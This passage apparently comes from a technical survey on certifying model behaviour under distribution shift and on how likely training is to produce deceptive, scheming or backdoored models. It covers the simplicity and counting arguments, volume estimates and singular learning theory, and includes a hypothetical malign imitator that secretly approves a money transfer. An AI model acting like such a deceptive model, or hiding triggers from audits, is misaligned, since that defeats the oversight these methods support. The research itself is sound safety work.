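For long texts, $\Lambda$ can be enormous even when the change seems mild. If each of 100 successive tokens becomes 10 percent more likely, the whole passage becomes $1.1^{100}$, or about 14,000, times as likely. If deployment contains any input that has zero probability under $D$, no finite $\Lambda$ is valid. We can count all such inputs as errors and apply $\Lambda$ only to the rest, which gives $R_{D'}(h)\le\Lambda R_D(h)+q$, where $q$ is the share of deployment inputs that have zero probability under $D$. If they make up 1 percent, the 20 percent in the example becomes 21. This bound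 covers a trigger absent from every sample, but only as part of the average, and the operator has to know $q$, which can't be estimated from training data.

Majumdar and colleagues limit the KL divergence of $D'$ from $D$ instead. This divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio over deployment inputs, so a few inputs can become much more common. Suppose the divergence is at most $B$, and the collision rate is $c$ under $D$ and $c'$ under $D'$. Then $\mathrm{kl}(c'\|c)\le B$, because sorting environments into "crash" and "no crash" cannot increase the divergence. Combining this with the PAC-Bayes bound on $c$ gives a bound on $c'$.

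They tested this by increasing the cylinders' average radius by 11 centimetres, which corresponds to a $B$ of about 0.08 nats. For comparison, the robot's radius is 27 centimetres.

| Training environments | Certificate for the original distribution | Certificate for any change within the limit | Measured collision rate with larger cylinders | Certificate after training on larger cylinders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
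| 500 | 10.7% | 27.6% | 8.1% | 17.0% |
| 1,000 | 8.9% | 23.8% | 8.0% | 13.8% |
| 5,000 | 7.0% | 19.7% | 8.2% | 11.0% |
| 10,000 | 6.6% | 18.5% | 8.0% | 9.6% |

Allowing for the change nearly triples the certificate. With a true collision rate of 5.6 percent on the original distribution, the certificate would still be about 17 percent even with unlimited data from that distribution. A sample of 500 environments with the larger cylinders gives a better certificate than 10,000 of the old ones, so an operator who can sample from the deployment distribution should do so.

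Majumdar and colleagues could calculate $B$ because they had designed both distributions. An operator usually can't calculate it. Samples can't establish that $B$ is finite either, because a single deployment input with zero training probability makes the divergence infinite, however rarely that input occurs. Assuming a finite $B$ therefore means assuming that no such input exists.

### Measuring the change with unlabelled inputs

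Research on domain adaptation deals with a common practical case, in which labelled examples come from one source and the model will work on another, for which only unlabelled inputs are available. The standard result is due to Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. For every hypothesis $h$ in a class $H$,

$$R_{D'}(h)\le R_D(h)+\tfrac12\,d_{H\Delta H}(D,D')+\lambda.$$

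An ordinary certificate bounds $R_D(h)$, the risk on the training source. Half the divergence $d_{H\Delta H}$ is the largest difference, over all pairs of hypotheses in $H$, between how often the pair disagrees under $D$ and how often it disagrees under $D'$. The term $\lambda$ is the smallest value of $R_D(h^*)+R_{D'}(h^*)$ for any $h^*$ in the class, so it is small only if a single hypothesis works well on both distributions.

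*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) sketches a proof in three steps. On deployment inputs, $h$ can be wrong only where $h^*$ is wrong or where the two disagree. Their disagreement under $D'$ exceeds their disagreement under $D$ by at most half the divergence. Under $D$, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, which happens with probability at most $R_D(h)+R_D(h^*)$. Combining these bounds gives the inequality. If a spam filter errs on 3 percent of training e-mails, half the divergence is 4 percentage points and $\lambda$ is 2 percentage points, the filter errs on at most 9 percent of the new e-mails.

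Unlabelled inputs are enough to estimate the divergence. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) explains that this amounts to training a classifier to tell the two sets of inputs apart, and the better the classifier does, the larger the divergence. For large neural networks, the bound can become vacuous. This happens if the class is rich enough to contain two hypotheses that agree on every training input and disagree on every deployment input, because half the divergence is then 1.

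Nobody can estimate $\lambda$ without labels from deployment. Suppose half of the deployment programs contain a string that appears in no training program. In one possible world the programs with this string are harmless, and in another they are malicious. The labelled training data and the unlabelled deployment data are the same in both worlds, so any learner must do badly in at least one. The inequality holds in both, but someone has to know that $\lambda$ is small before it can serve as a guarantee.

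The classifiers $f$ and $f^*$ from the trigger example never disagree under $D$, but if both belong to $H$ and they disagree on a fraction $q$ of deployment inputs, half the divergence is at least $q$. The bound for $f^*$ therefore accounts for a trigger that no labelled example contained, even if nobody knows what the trigger is. However, the divergence has to be estimated from deployment inputs that include the trigger. The estimate doesn't cover a trigger that first appears later, because that trigger changes the distribution again.

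Germain, Habrard and colleagues (2017), in *PAC-Bayes and Domain Adaptation*, replace the worst pair of hypotheses by an average over pairs drawn from the posterior $Q$. With only two possible labels, a disagreement means that exactly one of the two hypotheses is wrong. The average risk under $Q$ is therefore half the rate of disagreement plus the rate at which both are wrong together. One of their bounds uses the difference in average disagreement between the two distributions. Another uses a ratio between the distributions. In its simplest form, it reads

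$$\mathbb{E}_{h\sim Q}[R_{D'}(h)]\le \tfrac12\,\mathrm{dis}_{D'}(Q)+\Lambda\, e_D(Q)+\eta.$$

Here $\mathrm{dis}_{D'}(Q)$ is the average rate of disagreement on deployment inputs, $e_D(Q)$ is the rate of shared mistakes on training inputs, and $\eta$ allows for deployment inputs that $D$ cannot produce. On inputs that $D$ can produce, $\Lambda$ limits the ratio as before.

Suppose the hypotheses err on 6 percent of training inputs on average, and a random pair is wrong together on 2 percent. With $\Lambda=10$, multiplying the whole risk gives a bound of 60 percent. If the hypotheses disagree on 12 percent of deployment inputs and $\eta$ is zero, the new bound is 12/2 + 10 × 2 = 26 percent. The new bound is lower because it uses disagreement measured directly on unlabelled deployment inputs and multiplies only the shared mistakes by 10. This measurement can miss a hidden trigger, since hypotheses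 that all give the same wrong answer to the trigger do not disagree. If $D$ never produces the trigger, its whole effect is counted in $\eta$, which the operator again has to know.

### Declining unfamiliar inputs

A guarantee needs much weaker assumptions if the classifier may decline to answer. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) proves one that places no limit on how the inputs change. The learner receives $n$ labelled examples from $D$ and $n$ unlabelled inputs from $D'$. It returns a classifier $h$ and a set of inputs that $h$ will answer, and rejects all other inputs.

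The algorithm, Rejectron, first trains $h$ in the ordinary way. It then searches the class for another classifier that agrees with $h$ on the training inputs but disagrees with it on many of the deployment inputs. It rejects all inputs on which the two differ, and repeats the search until no classifier in the class disagrees with $h$ on more than a small fraction $\varepsilon$ of the deployment inputs. This works because the correct function is in the class, so if $h$ were still wrong about more than that fraction, the search would have found the correct function and continued.

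For a class of VC dimension $d$, the theorem says that with probability at least $1-\delta$, the learner wrongly answers at most a fraction $2\varepsilon$ of future inputs from $D'$ and rejects at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs from $D$, where

$$\varepsilon=\sqrt{\frac{8d\ln 2n}{n}}+\frac{8\ln(16/\delta)}{n}.$$

With $d=10$, a million labelled and a million unlabelled examples, $\varepsilon$ is about 3.4 percent. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no learner can improve on the $\sqrt{d/n}$ rate by more than constant and logarithmic factors. With a VC dimension of a billion, reducing $\varepsilon$ to 10 percent would take about 25 trillion labelled examples, which rules out the method in this form for large networks.

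The theorem cannot limit how many deployment inputs the learner rejects, because if deployment has nothing in common with training, rejecting everything may be the only safe choice. In an experiment with handwritten letters, a version of the algorithm was trained on lower-case letters and then tested on a mixture of both cases. It was accurate on the letters it answered, and most of the ones it rejected were capitals. Goldwasser and colleagues warn that rejections can also fall mainly on groups of people underrepresented in the training data, and say the method should not be used in such cases.

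The operator doesn't need to know anything about $D'$ in advance, but does need a batch of its inputs, and the correct answer to each input must stay the same. The guarantee covers a trigger that is absent from the labelled data, provided the trigger is common in the batch. In the example with $f$ and $f^*$, the search would find $f$, which disagrees with $f^*$ on many of the new programs, and reject those programs. A second theorem extends this to batches that an adversary composes with full knowledge of $h$. But both theorems allow a fraction of errors. For a batch of a million inputs and $d=10$, the adversarial version allows about 20,000 wrong answers, so it doesn't rule out a backdoor that a user triggers by typing a password once.

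Rejectron also needs to find the classifier with the fewest errors on a given dataset, which is computationally intractable even for some very simple classes. *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2023) avoids this by letting the learner reject the whole deployment batch. If the learner accepts the batch, its classifier must have low error on the deployment distribution. If the training and deployment distributions are the same, the learner must accept with high probability, which rules out a learner that always rejects.

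One of their methods compares moments, which are averages of products of a few input coordinates. If the moments differ between training and deployment, it rejects the batch. Otherwise, it fits a polynomial to the training labels. The squared difference between two polynomials is also a polynomial, so when the moments match, the average squared difference is about the same on both distributions, and two polynomials that nearly agree in training also nearly agree in deployment. The method works for classes that polynomials approximate well, such as small decision trees, but its guarantee assumes that the training distribution has a convenient shape, such as a bell curve. For some other classes, every algorithm takes time exponential in the number of input coordinates.

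Klivans and colleagues also show that an error proportional to $\lambda$ is unavoidable if no hypothesis in the class fits both distributions perfectly. Letting the model reject inputs therefore does not help when the labels change but the inputs look the same.

Later work has made these tests more practical. Early tests could reject a batch over a tiny change, but *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024) gives learners that accept moderate changes. *Efficient Discrepancy Testing for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2024) tests disagreement only with the classifier the learner will output, which is much easier than comparing all pairs of classifiers. *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (2025) extends efficient testing to regression with some neural networks. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) applies abstention to policies that imitate demonstrations,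 so they can stop partway through a task when the dynamics have changed.

Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, prove that, without assumptions on the training distribution, an efficient algorithm that accepts or rejects whole batches yields an efficient algorithm that decides about each input, and vice versa. A learner that rejects a batch has distinguished the deployment sample from the training sample. Their construction combines many such weak distinctions to find regions that contain mostly deployment inputs, and rejects only the inputs in those regions.

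Rejecting individual inputs is computationally hard even for halfspaces, which are classifiers that draw one flat boundary through the input space. This equivalence implies that rejecting batches is hard too. Efficient guarantees therefore need either an assumption about the training distribution or some extra source of information. Klivans and colleagues show that, for halfspaces, it is enough to let the learner choose points and ask for their labels before it sees any deployment inputs.

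### Limiting what the model can read

A different kind of guarantee restricts the model's view of its input and assumes nothing about how often inputs occur. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways for a language model to solve a problem with many parts. In chain-of-thought reasoning, the model writes every step into one growing text and can read all of it. A recursive model opens a separate context for each subproblem, solves it there, and passes back only the answer.

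Let $x$ be the complete text so far and $\Pi(x)$ the part available to a recursive model. The central assumption is that the correct next token depends only on $\Pi(x)$, so the correct rule has the form $g(\Pi(x))$. In add(square(double(2)), 1), for example, the value of double(2) does not depend on the rest of the expression. The analysis concerns an idealised learner that picks the rule with the shortest description among those that fit all the training data.

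Recursion makes little difference on the training distribution. A chain-of-thought model can work out which part of the text is relevant and apply the same rule to it, though it must be larger by a constant factor. Its compression bound therefore differs from the recursive model's by only about that factor.

Yang and colleagues prove a guarantee for recursive models that holds outside the training distribution. If a model reads only $\Pi(x)$, the visible part of a text $x$, and fits the training data, it is correct on every text whose visible part occurred in training, whatever surrounds that part. This is because the model receives the same input as in training and so gives the same answer, which is still correct by assumption. Unlike the other guarantees, this one has no error rate or failure probability, but it does not cover new subproblems.

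They also prove that a preference for short descriptions can cause failures. Suppose a rule that reads the complete text fits the training data and is shorter than every fitting rule that reads only the visible part. Then the shorter rule solves some subproblem within a training text but gets it wrong when the subproblem appears alone. Otherwise, the rule would still fit when applied to the visible part alone, which contradicts the assumption that every such rule is longer. So a code that gives a tight bound on the training distribution can favour a rule that fails elsewhere.

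Yang and colleagues tested this with small transformers that evaluated arithmetic expressions modulo 10. Both the recursive and the chain-of-thought models were almost perfect on traces no longer than those in training. On traces 1.5 to 2 times as long, the recursive model was 99.6 percent accurate, while the chain-of-thought model fell to 14.2 percent. Beyond five times the training length, the recursive model's accuracy fell to 76.4 percent. Some subproblems in these traces were longer than any in training, so the theorem did not apply to them.

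In another test, an intermediate value always equalled the final answer during training. When the two no longer matched, the chain-of-thought model answered with the intermediate value 92.7 percent of the time and was right 7 percent of the time. The recursive model, which had no access to that value, was right 87.3 percent of the time.

Hiding context from an agent protects against a trigger that no sample has contained, provided the trigger is in the hidden part. An agent that receives only one function to check cannot respond to a date or password elsewhere in the conversation. An operator can verify this from the software that assembles the model's input, without knowing how often any trigger will occur. But the operator must also know that the hidden text is irrelevant to the correct answer, which is plausible for arithmetic but much less so for judging whether a request is harmful.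 If the date or password appears in the function itself, the visible part is new and the theorem gives no guarantee.

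## How much prior weight deceptive models carry

The guarantees for changed distributions all require some knowledge of deployment. An alternative is to bound the chance that training produces a deceptive model. A model without a hidden motive cannot act on one, whatever inputs it receives, though it could still make ordinary mistakes on unfamiliar inputs.

In a PAC-Bayes certificate, the prior only divides the allowed failure probability among models, and a poor prior shows up as a wide margin. But training data can't show whether a prior gives the right odds between an honest model and a deceptive one that behaves identically in training. Both models give the same probability to every training example, so Bayes' rule leaves the prior odds between them unchanged. If the prior makes the deceptive model a billion times less likely than the honest one, so does the posterior, even if real training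 runs produce the deceptive one half the time. The prior therefore has to describe correctly what training produces.

If auditors could reliably recognise deceptive models, they would not need a prior. If 300 independent training runs produced no deceptive model, they could conclude with 95 percent confidence that the chance of a run producing one is at most about 1 percent. But nobody has a reliable test for deception, and training a leading model 300 times would cost far too much.

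### The transfer inequality

A natural first choice of prior is the initialization distribution $P$, which developers know exactly because their software draws from it. Let $m$ be the probability that a network drawn from $P$ is deceptive. Let $Q$ be the distribution of networks after training, and $q$ the probability that a network drawn from $Q$ is deceptive.

The Donsker–Varadhan inequality, which connected prior and posterior in the PAC-Bayes proof, also connects $m$ and $q$. Let $g(h)$ be $\ln(1/m)$ if $h$ is deceptive and 0 if it is not. The average of $g$ under $Q$ is then $q\ln(1/m)$. Under $P$, the quantity $e^{g}$ equals $1/m$ with probability $m$ and 1 otherwise, so its average is $1+(1-m)$, which is less than 2. Hence

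$$q \le \frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln 2}{\ln(1/m)}.$$

Suppose $m=2^{-1000}$, so that $\ln(1/m)$ is about 693. If the KL divergence is 50 nats, at most 50.7/693, or about 7 percent, of trained networks are deceptive. If it is 7,000 nats, or roughly 10,000 bits, as for the classifier in the earlier example, the bound is about 1,000 percent, which is vacuous.

The bound is close to the best possible given only these two numbers. A training process that returned a deceptive network 7.2 percent of the time, and otherwise returned the random network unchanged, would also have a divergence of about 50 nats.

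A poor choice of $P$ raises the KL term, as it does in a PAC-Bayes bound. But a PAC-Bayes bound divides that term by the number of examples, so enough data can offset the increase. Here the divisor is $\ln(1/m)$, which does not grow with more data.

A divergence as small as 50 nats is realistic for a small change to an existing model. The 80-bit update to a safety judge, for example, has a divergence of at most 55 nats. But $P$ would then be the distribution of pretrained models with a random update, and someone would have to show that deceptive models have a weight of only $2^{-1000}$ under it.

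For training from scratch, the inequality is almost useless. Deceptive networks and capable honest networks are both very rare under $P$, because a network with random weights does nothing coherent. Suppose that networks able to do the task have a total prior probability of $2^{-1{,}000{,}000}$, and that deceptive networks make up a thousandth of that. If training samples from the capable networks in proportion to their prior probability, the KL divergence is a million bits and $\log_2(1/m)$ is about 1,000,010. The bound on the probability of deception is then 99.999 percent, although the true probability is 0.1 percent.

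### Comparing only the models that fit

In that example, nearly all of the divergence comes from learning the task, which honest and deceptive models have in common. We can remove it by conditioning on the data. Suppose training worked like drawing networks from $P$ until one of them fits. Then

$$\frac{\Pr[\text{deceptive}\mid\text{fits}]}{\Pr[\text{honest}\mid\text{fits}]}=\frac{P(\text{deceptive and fits})}{P(\text{honest and fits})}.$$

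Among models that fit the training data, the tiny probability of fitting at all cancels, so only the relative prior weight of deceptive and honest models matters. Under a description-length prior, a deceptive model that takes $k$ bits more than an honest one has $2^{-k}$ times its weight. If their lengths differ by ten bits, the shorter one is about a thousand times more likely. The same kind of ratio appears in proofs about online learners that can ask for help. A 2026 theorem conditions on a narrow band of losses instead of a perfect fit.

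Real training adjusts weights step by step, so these odds apply only if it behaves roughly like random sampling. There is some evidence that it does. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) describes an earlier experiment in which researchers drew random weights until a network reached a low training loss. On very simple tasks, these networks generalized about as well as networks trained by gradient descent. But separate fine-tuning runs on the same data sometimes produce language models that generalize quite differently, which suggests that the route through training also matters.

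Scherlis and Belrose give an exact formula for the difference. For two sets of networks $A$ and $B$,

$$\ln\frac{Q(A)}{Q(B)}=\ln\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}+\ln\frac{\text{mean density in }A}{\text{mean density in }B}.$$

The density at a point is the probability that training ends there divided by the probability that initialization starts there. If deceptive networks have a thousandth of the honest networks' weight under $P$ but 4,000 times their average density, training is four times as likely to produce a deceptive network as an honest one. Scherlis and Belrose doubt that the density term vanishes for real networks, but they find it plausible that volume matters more than density when both sets have low training loss.

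### The simplicity argument

In the talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022), Hubinger argued that the comparison favours deception. The argument assumes training so varied and demanding that a model can do well only if it fully understands what its developers want. Such a model could have the developers' objective built in, or it could have a pointer, meaning an instruction to find out what the developers want and do it. A deceptive model has some other long-term goal and behaves well in training because doing so serves that goal.

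Hubinger treats each model as a combination of a world model, a search procedure and a goal. The models need much the same knowledge and planning ability, so their description lengths differ mainly because of their goals. A built-in objective has to be spelled out in full, and a pointer to the objective has to pick out the right thing in every situation. A deceptive model needs only the simplest goal that extends beyond training, such as collecting gold coins. More complicated training objectives therefore lengthen the descriptions of the honest models but not of the deceptive one.

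The weak step is estimating the length of the pointer, the part of an honest model that refers to what the developers want. By assumption, the world model already contains an accurate account of this, so the honest model only has to refer to it. Hubinger expects an accurate reference to take many bits, and compares the problem to a duckling that follows the first thing it sees. This rule is short and usually finds the mother, but it fails if a human raised the duckling. A deceptive model needs extra machinery too, because its goal must extend beyond training and it must reliably conclude that good behaviour serves that goal. Nobody can estimate the length of either the pointer or the deceptive goal to within ten bits, and a ten-bit difference changes the odds by a factor of about a thousand. If the deceptive goal takes 30 bits, the odds are a thousand to one in favour of deception with a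 40-bit pointer and a thousand to one against with a 20-bit pointer.

A preference for fast computation favours honest models, because a deceptive model has to do extra reasoning to get from its own goal to the behaviour that training rewards. Hubinger doubts that this helps much. In the experiments the talk describes, networks just large enough to fit the training data had the worst test performance. Hubinger takes this as evidence that developers will keep moving towards larger models, in which computation is less of a constraint.

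Hubinger also says that researchers have a poor understanding of training's biases, and does not claim to know the size of the gap. A simple measure such as combining several models might be enough to overcome a ten-bit gap in favour of deception, but if the gap is 10,000 bits, developers may have to change training fundamentally. The argument is also weaker when the objective is simple, and Hubinger guesses that models trained only to predict text will not be deceptive.

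This argument applies when the route through training hardly matters. If the route does matter, Hubinger argues that the one to deception is short. A partly trained model has crude goals that only roughly match what the developers want. Making those goals long-term gives the model a reason to use everything it knows about the training process, so its performance improves immediately. This is a claim about the density in the formula above, and it does not depend on how many deceptive networks there are.

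### The counting argument

A related argument is based on the number of possible goals instead of their length. AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith presents it in the report *Scheming AIs* (2023), where he calls deceptive models schemers. An honest model needs a fairly specific goal to earn high reward in training, whereas a schemer can earn it with almost any long-term goal. There are therefore "more" schemers that do well, so training will probably select one. Carlsmith puts more trust in a looser version, in which scheming only deserves substantial probability unless someone can explain why training would avoid it.

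In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks never generalize. Their example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 of the 100 million possible problems. There are 19,999 possible sums, so a function picked at random from all those that fit the 992 problems would answer a new problem correctly about once in 19,999 tries. Yet trained networks do generalize, and wider ones usually do so better. Networks that fit their training data but fail on new data also exist. In one experiment, researchers deliberately trained networks to have near-perfect training accuracy but a test accuracy below 53 percent, where guessing gives 50. Ordinary training on the same task reached 98.5 percent.

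Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, which gives every outcome equal probability unless there is a reason to favour some. The probabilities then depend on how one divides up the outcomes. For example, one can divide a die's resting positions into six faces or into all possible angles of rotation, and giving every angle equal probability would lead one to predict wrongly that dice often come to rest on a corner.

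In the comments on the essay, Hubinger replied that the addition example counts the wrong things. A function may have many implementations, and simple functions have more because they leave more of the program free to vary. Another commenter illustrated this with a network that has a megabyte of memory. A lookup table that fills half of it leaves 4 million bits free. A general rule that takes one kilobyte leaves 7,992,000 bits free, so it has $2^{3{,}992{,}000}$ times as many implementations as the table. Counting programs this way correctly predicts that the network will generalize.

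Steven Byrnes added that counting and measuring simplicity are the same argument when done properly. Suppose there are $2^{50}$ possible long-term goals and each takes 50 bits to specify. Specifying one particular goal reduces a deceptive model's prior weight by a factor of $2^{50}$, but there are $2^{50}$ such models, so their total weight is the same as if specifying the goal took no bits. That leaves Hubinger's comparison between the machinery for deception and the specification of an honest goal.

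Belrose and Pope's example refutes an equal weighting of functions, but it is weak evidence against deception. A deceptive model would also answer new addition problems correctly, so generalization within the training distribution does not distinguish it from an honest model.

Their two other objections bear more directly on the comparison. The first is that a network may have no separate component for its goal, only many context-dependent habits that people describe as a goal. If so, Hubinger's division into world model, search procedure and goal is the wrong way to count bits. The second is that training favours functions whose outputs change little when the input changes a little, whereas deception requires a sharp change in response to a subtle cue. This objection rightly concerns the actual biases of training, but the cue may be easy for the network to detect. In the experiments on test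 awareness, a simple linear function of a model's activations could separate test prompts from real ones.

Belrose and Pope put the chance of deception arising without anyone training for it at perhaps 0.1 percent or less, a figure they judged rather than calculated. Hubinger likewise said there was no airtight mathematical argument for the opposite view. *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) describes a counting argument as inferring that we will probably draw an X because there are many more Xs than Ys and we have no strong reason to expect a Y. Applying this inference to neural networks requires a measure of how many Xs there are, and the initialization distribution is the obvious candidate.

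### Measuring the volume of a trained network

Scherlis and Belrose estimate how likely it is that random initialization would produce a network that behaves almost exactly like a given trained one. They measure how far the trained weights can move in a random direction before the network's outputs differ from the original outputs by a set amount, usually an average KL divergence of 0.01 nats. They repeat this for between 100 and 3,000 directions and combine the distances into an estimate of the volume of the region around the trained weights, weighted by the initialization distribution.

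For Pythia 31M, a language model with about 31 million parameters, the estimate is one in $10^{360{,}000{,}000}$. That corresponds to about 1.2 billion bits, or 39 per parameter, which is more than the 32 bits needed to store a weight at full precision.

This figure is almost certainly a lower bound on the probability, possibly a very loose one. In $n$ dimensions, volume grows with the $n$th power of distance, so for Pythia, a direction in which the region extends 1 percent further contributes about $10^{134{,}000}$ times as much volume. A few extremely long directions can therefore account for nearly all the volume, and random sampling will probably miss them. Scherlis and Belrose improve the estimate by sampling more often in directions where the outputs change slowly, using information that the training software already stores. They say it remains unclear how close their estimate is to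 the true value.

The estimates roughly match expectations. The volume around Pythia shrank during training, as it should if the network was storing more information. Scherlis and Belrose also trained ordinary and "poisoned" image classifiers on CIFAR-10, each with 3.4 million parameters. The poisoned networks had an extra term in their loss that rewarded mistakes on a separate set of images. They ended up with a smaller estimated volume than the ordinary networks, even when Scherlis and Belrose measured it only on training images that both kinds classified equally well. For much of training, though, the poisoned networks had the larger volume, because the extra term slowed their learning.

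This is encouraging for safety because measurements on the shared images reflected a difference in behaviour on other images. Scherlis and Belrose hope that such methods can eventually detect backdoors and scheming. But the poisoned networks would have failed an ordinary test set, which a deceptive model would pass.

Several problems prevent these measurements from giving the odds of deception:

- They define a region by behaviour on sampled inputs. If changing a few weights removes a trigger that never appears in the sample, networks with and without the trigger belong to the same region.
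- They cover the surroundings of one trained network. The deceptive set would include every deceptive network that fits the data, in regions that nobody has located.
- Two lower bounds cannot show which of two true volumes is larger.
- A difference of ten bits changes the odds a thousandfold, so an estimate of 1.2 billion bits would have to be accurate to about one part in 100 million. For Pythia, merely allowing ten times as much difference in the outputs multiplies the estimated volume by about $10^{15{,}000{,}000}$.

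Even a perfect volume measurement would leave out the density term. Scherlis and Belrose suggest measuring the set of starting points from which training leads to a given behaviour. The weight of that set under $P$ would be almost exactly the probability that training produces the behaviour. To apply this to deception, researchers would still need a way to recognise it.

### Singular learning theory

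Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, predicts how a Bayesian learner divides its posterior among regions of weights as data accumulate. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, apply it to the choice between a simple but misaligned solution $u$ and a complex but aligned solution $v$. After $n$ examples, the log-odds in favour of the region around $u$ are approximately

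$$n\,\big[\ell_n(v)-\ell_n(u)\big]+\big[\lambda(v)-\lambda(u)\big]\ln n.$$

Here $\ell_n$ is the average loss on the data in nats, and $\lambda$ is the local learning coefficient, a measure of complexity. The volume of weights whose loss is within $c$ of the minimum shrinks like $c^\lambda$ as $c$ becomes small. With $\lambda=5$, making $c$ ten times smaller makes the volume 100,000 times smaller.

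Suppose the aligned solution has a loss 0.001 nats per example lower than the misaligned solution, but a learning coefficient 100 higher. The posterior then favours the misaligned solution until there are about 1.4 million training examples, and the aligned one after that. Training data can therefore specify the right behaviour perfectly and still lead a learner to a simpler, worse solution if there are too few examples.

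When a deceptive model fits the data perfectly, the loss difference is zero, so the odds are roughly $n$ raised to the difference in coefficients. With a million examples, the odds are $10^{60}$ to one in favour of the deceptive model if its coefficient is lower by ten, and $10^{60}$ to one against it if its coefficient is higher by ten. More data therefore increases the odds for whichever model has the lower coefficient, even though none of the data distinguishes the two models' motives.

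These results are for Bayesian learners, but Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite an experiment suggesting that ordinary training can behave similarly. Small transformers learning to solve regression problems first approached a general solution with a low estimated coefficient, then moved to a more complex one that memorised the training tasks. This supports a trade-off between accuracy and complexity, but neither solution involved deception.

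The coefficient has the same limitation as the volume estimates. It depends on the loss over the training distribution, so weights that affect only unseen inputs add nothing to it. If a trigger uses such weights, the region around the triggered network also contains networks with a different trigger or none. The formula gives the prior weight of the whole region, and the prior determines how much of it belongs to networks with a trigger.

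### Which language to count bits in

The simplicity argument also depends on the language used to describe the models. Carlsmith begins the discussion of simplicity in *Simplicity arguments for scheming* by complaining that the concept is often "problematically vague". If one language has a short word for "what the developers intended" and in another it must be defined from scratch, the honest model may be shorter than the deceptive one in the first language and longer in the second.

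The length of a translator limits how much two general-purpose languages can disagree about a model's description length. If programs of 1,000 bits can translate each language into the other, switching languages adds at most 1,000 bits to any model's description, which would barely widen the margin of the 10,000-bit classifier's certificate. But one model's description may become 1,000 bits longer while another's becomes 1,000 bits shorter, so the odds between them can change by a factor of up to $2^{2000}$. Showing that one model is ten bits simpler therefore gives no reliable odds unless we can also justify the choice of language.

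Belrose and Pope argue that intuitions about which goals sound simple provide no independent evidence, because simple models are likely only if the description language gives short descriptions to whatever training tends to produce. Using the initialization distribution as the prior avoids an arbitrary choice of language, because the architecture and the random initial weights determine the probability of every set of networks. That probability can differ between architectures, so an estimate for one might not hold for another.

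## A Bayesian imitator that asks for help

Nobody yet knows whether a realistic prior gives more weight to honest models or to deceptive ones. A learner that keeps many hypotheses may not need the answer. A deceptive hypothesis has to disagree with the true one at the moment of betrayal, so a learner that still gives the true one substantial weight can stop there and ask a person. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) turns this idea into theorems about a program that imitates a human demonstrator.

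### A limit on total loss

The theorems build on a guarantee for Bayesian prediction that needs no fixed distribution. Take a countable list of hypotheses $\nu_i$ with prior weights $w_i$, each of which gives probabilities for the next observation after any history. The Bayesian mixture gives a sequence $x$ the probability $\xi(x)=\sum_i w_i\nu_i(x)$. No term in this sum is negative, so $\xi(x)\ge w_i\nu_i(x)$ for every $i$. Taking logarithms, as Ebtekar and colleagues do, gives

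$$\log_2\frac{1}{\xi(x)}-\log_2\frac{1}{\nu_i(x)}\le\log_2\frac{1}{w_i}.$$

The left side is the mixture's total log loss minus that of hypothesis $i$. The inequality holds for every sequence, even one an adversary chooses, and it has no failure probability because nothing in it is random. If some hypothesis with a weight of $2^{-100}$ predicts well, the mixture's total loss is at most 100 bits higher than that hypothesis's. Over a million predictions, that averages at most 0.0001 bits per prediction.

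A single disastrous error can fit within this allowance. Suppose a program imitates an accountant by sampling actions from the mixture. The true hypothesis about the accountant has weight $2^{-100}$. A malign hypothesis, which predicts correctly until an error would serve some end of its own, has weight $2^{-80}$. The two make the same predictions for a million steps, so the odds stay at about a million to one in favour of the malign one. Then someone asks the program to transfer all the firm's money abroad. The accountant would refuse, but the malign hypothesis predicts approval. If these two hypotheses dominate the mixture, the mixture gives refusal a probability of about one in a million, and the program almost certainly sends the money. This error uses 20 bits of the allowance, which is enough for five such errors.

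### Background information

Ebtekar and colleagues show that experience alone cannot determine the weights $w_i$. In their toy model of evolution, each creature computes a fixed function on the numbers 0 to 18, and it survives a day if its function returns that day's number unchanged. After three days with the numbers 4, 8 and 11, every survivor returns those three correctly. But if the first population contained all possible functions equally often, only one survivor in 19 will return a new number correctly on the fourth day, which is no better than chance. Selection helps with new numbers only if the first population already favoured suitable functions. The same counting argument applies to a learner that has solved many whole problems and must predict the next one.

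They propose favouring hypotheses that have short descriptions given everything the learner can already access. A file containing all of *Hamlet* is long, but a reader who has the play at hand needs only the words "Text of Hamlet". They prove that a universal mixture with access to such background can lose to another predictor by at most a constant plus the information about the data that the other predictor's code adds to the background. The mixture includes all programs, so no computer can calculate it exactly.

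Background information could help an imitator by giving the true hypothesis a much higher weight. A description of one accountant written from scratch would have to include English, human psychology and tax law, whereas a learner with a large library could refer to these in a few bits. But a malign hypothesis also has to predict the accountant, so the library shortens its description too. Background information therefore reduces the allowance $\log_2(1/w_{\text{true}})$ without necessarily improving the prior ratio $w_{\text{mal}}/w_{\text{true}}$.

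### Acting where the leading hypotheses agree

Earlier theory on imitation assumed an environment that restarts, as when a driving program gets a new car after every crash. Cohen and colleagues wanted a guarantee for a single run without restarts. Their example is a sales representative who writes to potential clients and cannot start a relationship over.

The imitator updates the weights of its hypotheses by Bayes' rule whenever the demonstrator chooses an action. It ranks the hypotheses by weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined weight of itself and all those ranked above it. It picks each action with a probability equal to the lowest that any kept hypothesis assigns to it. These minimums usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability, the imitator asks the demonstrator to choose.

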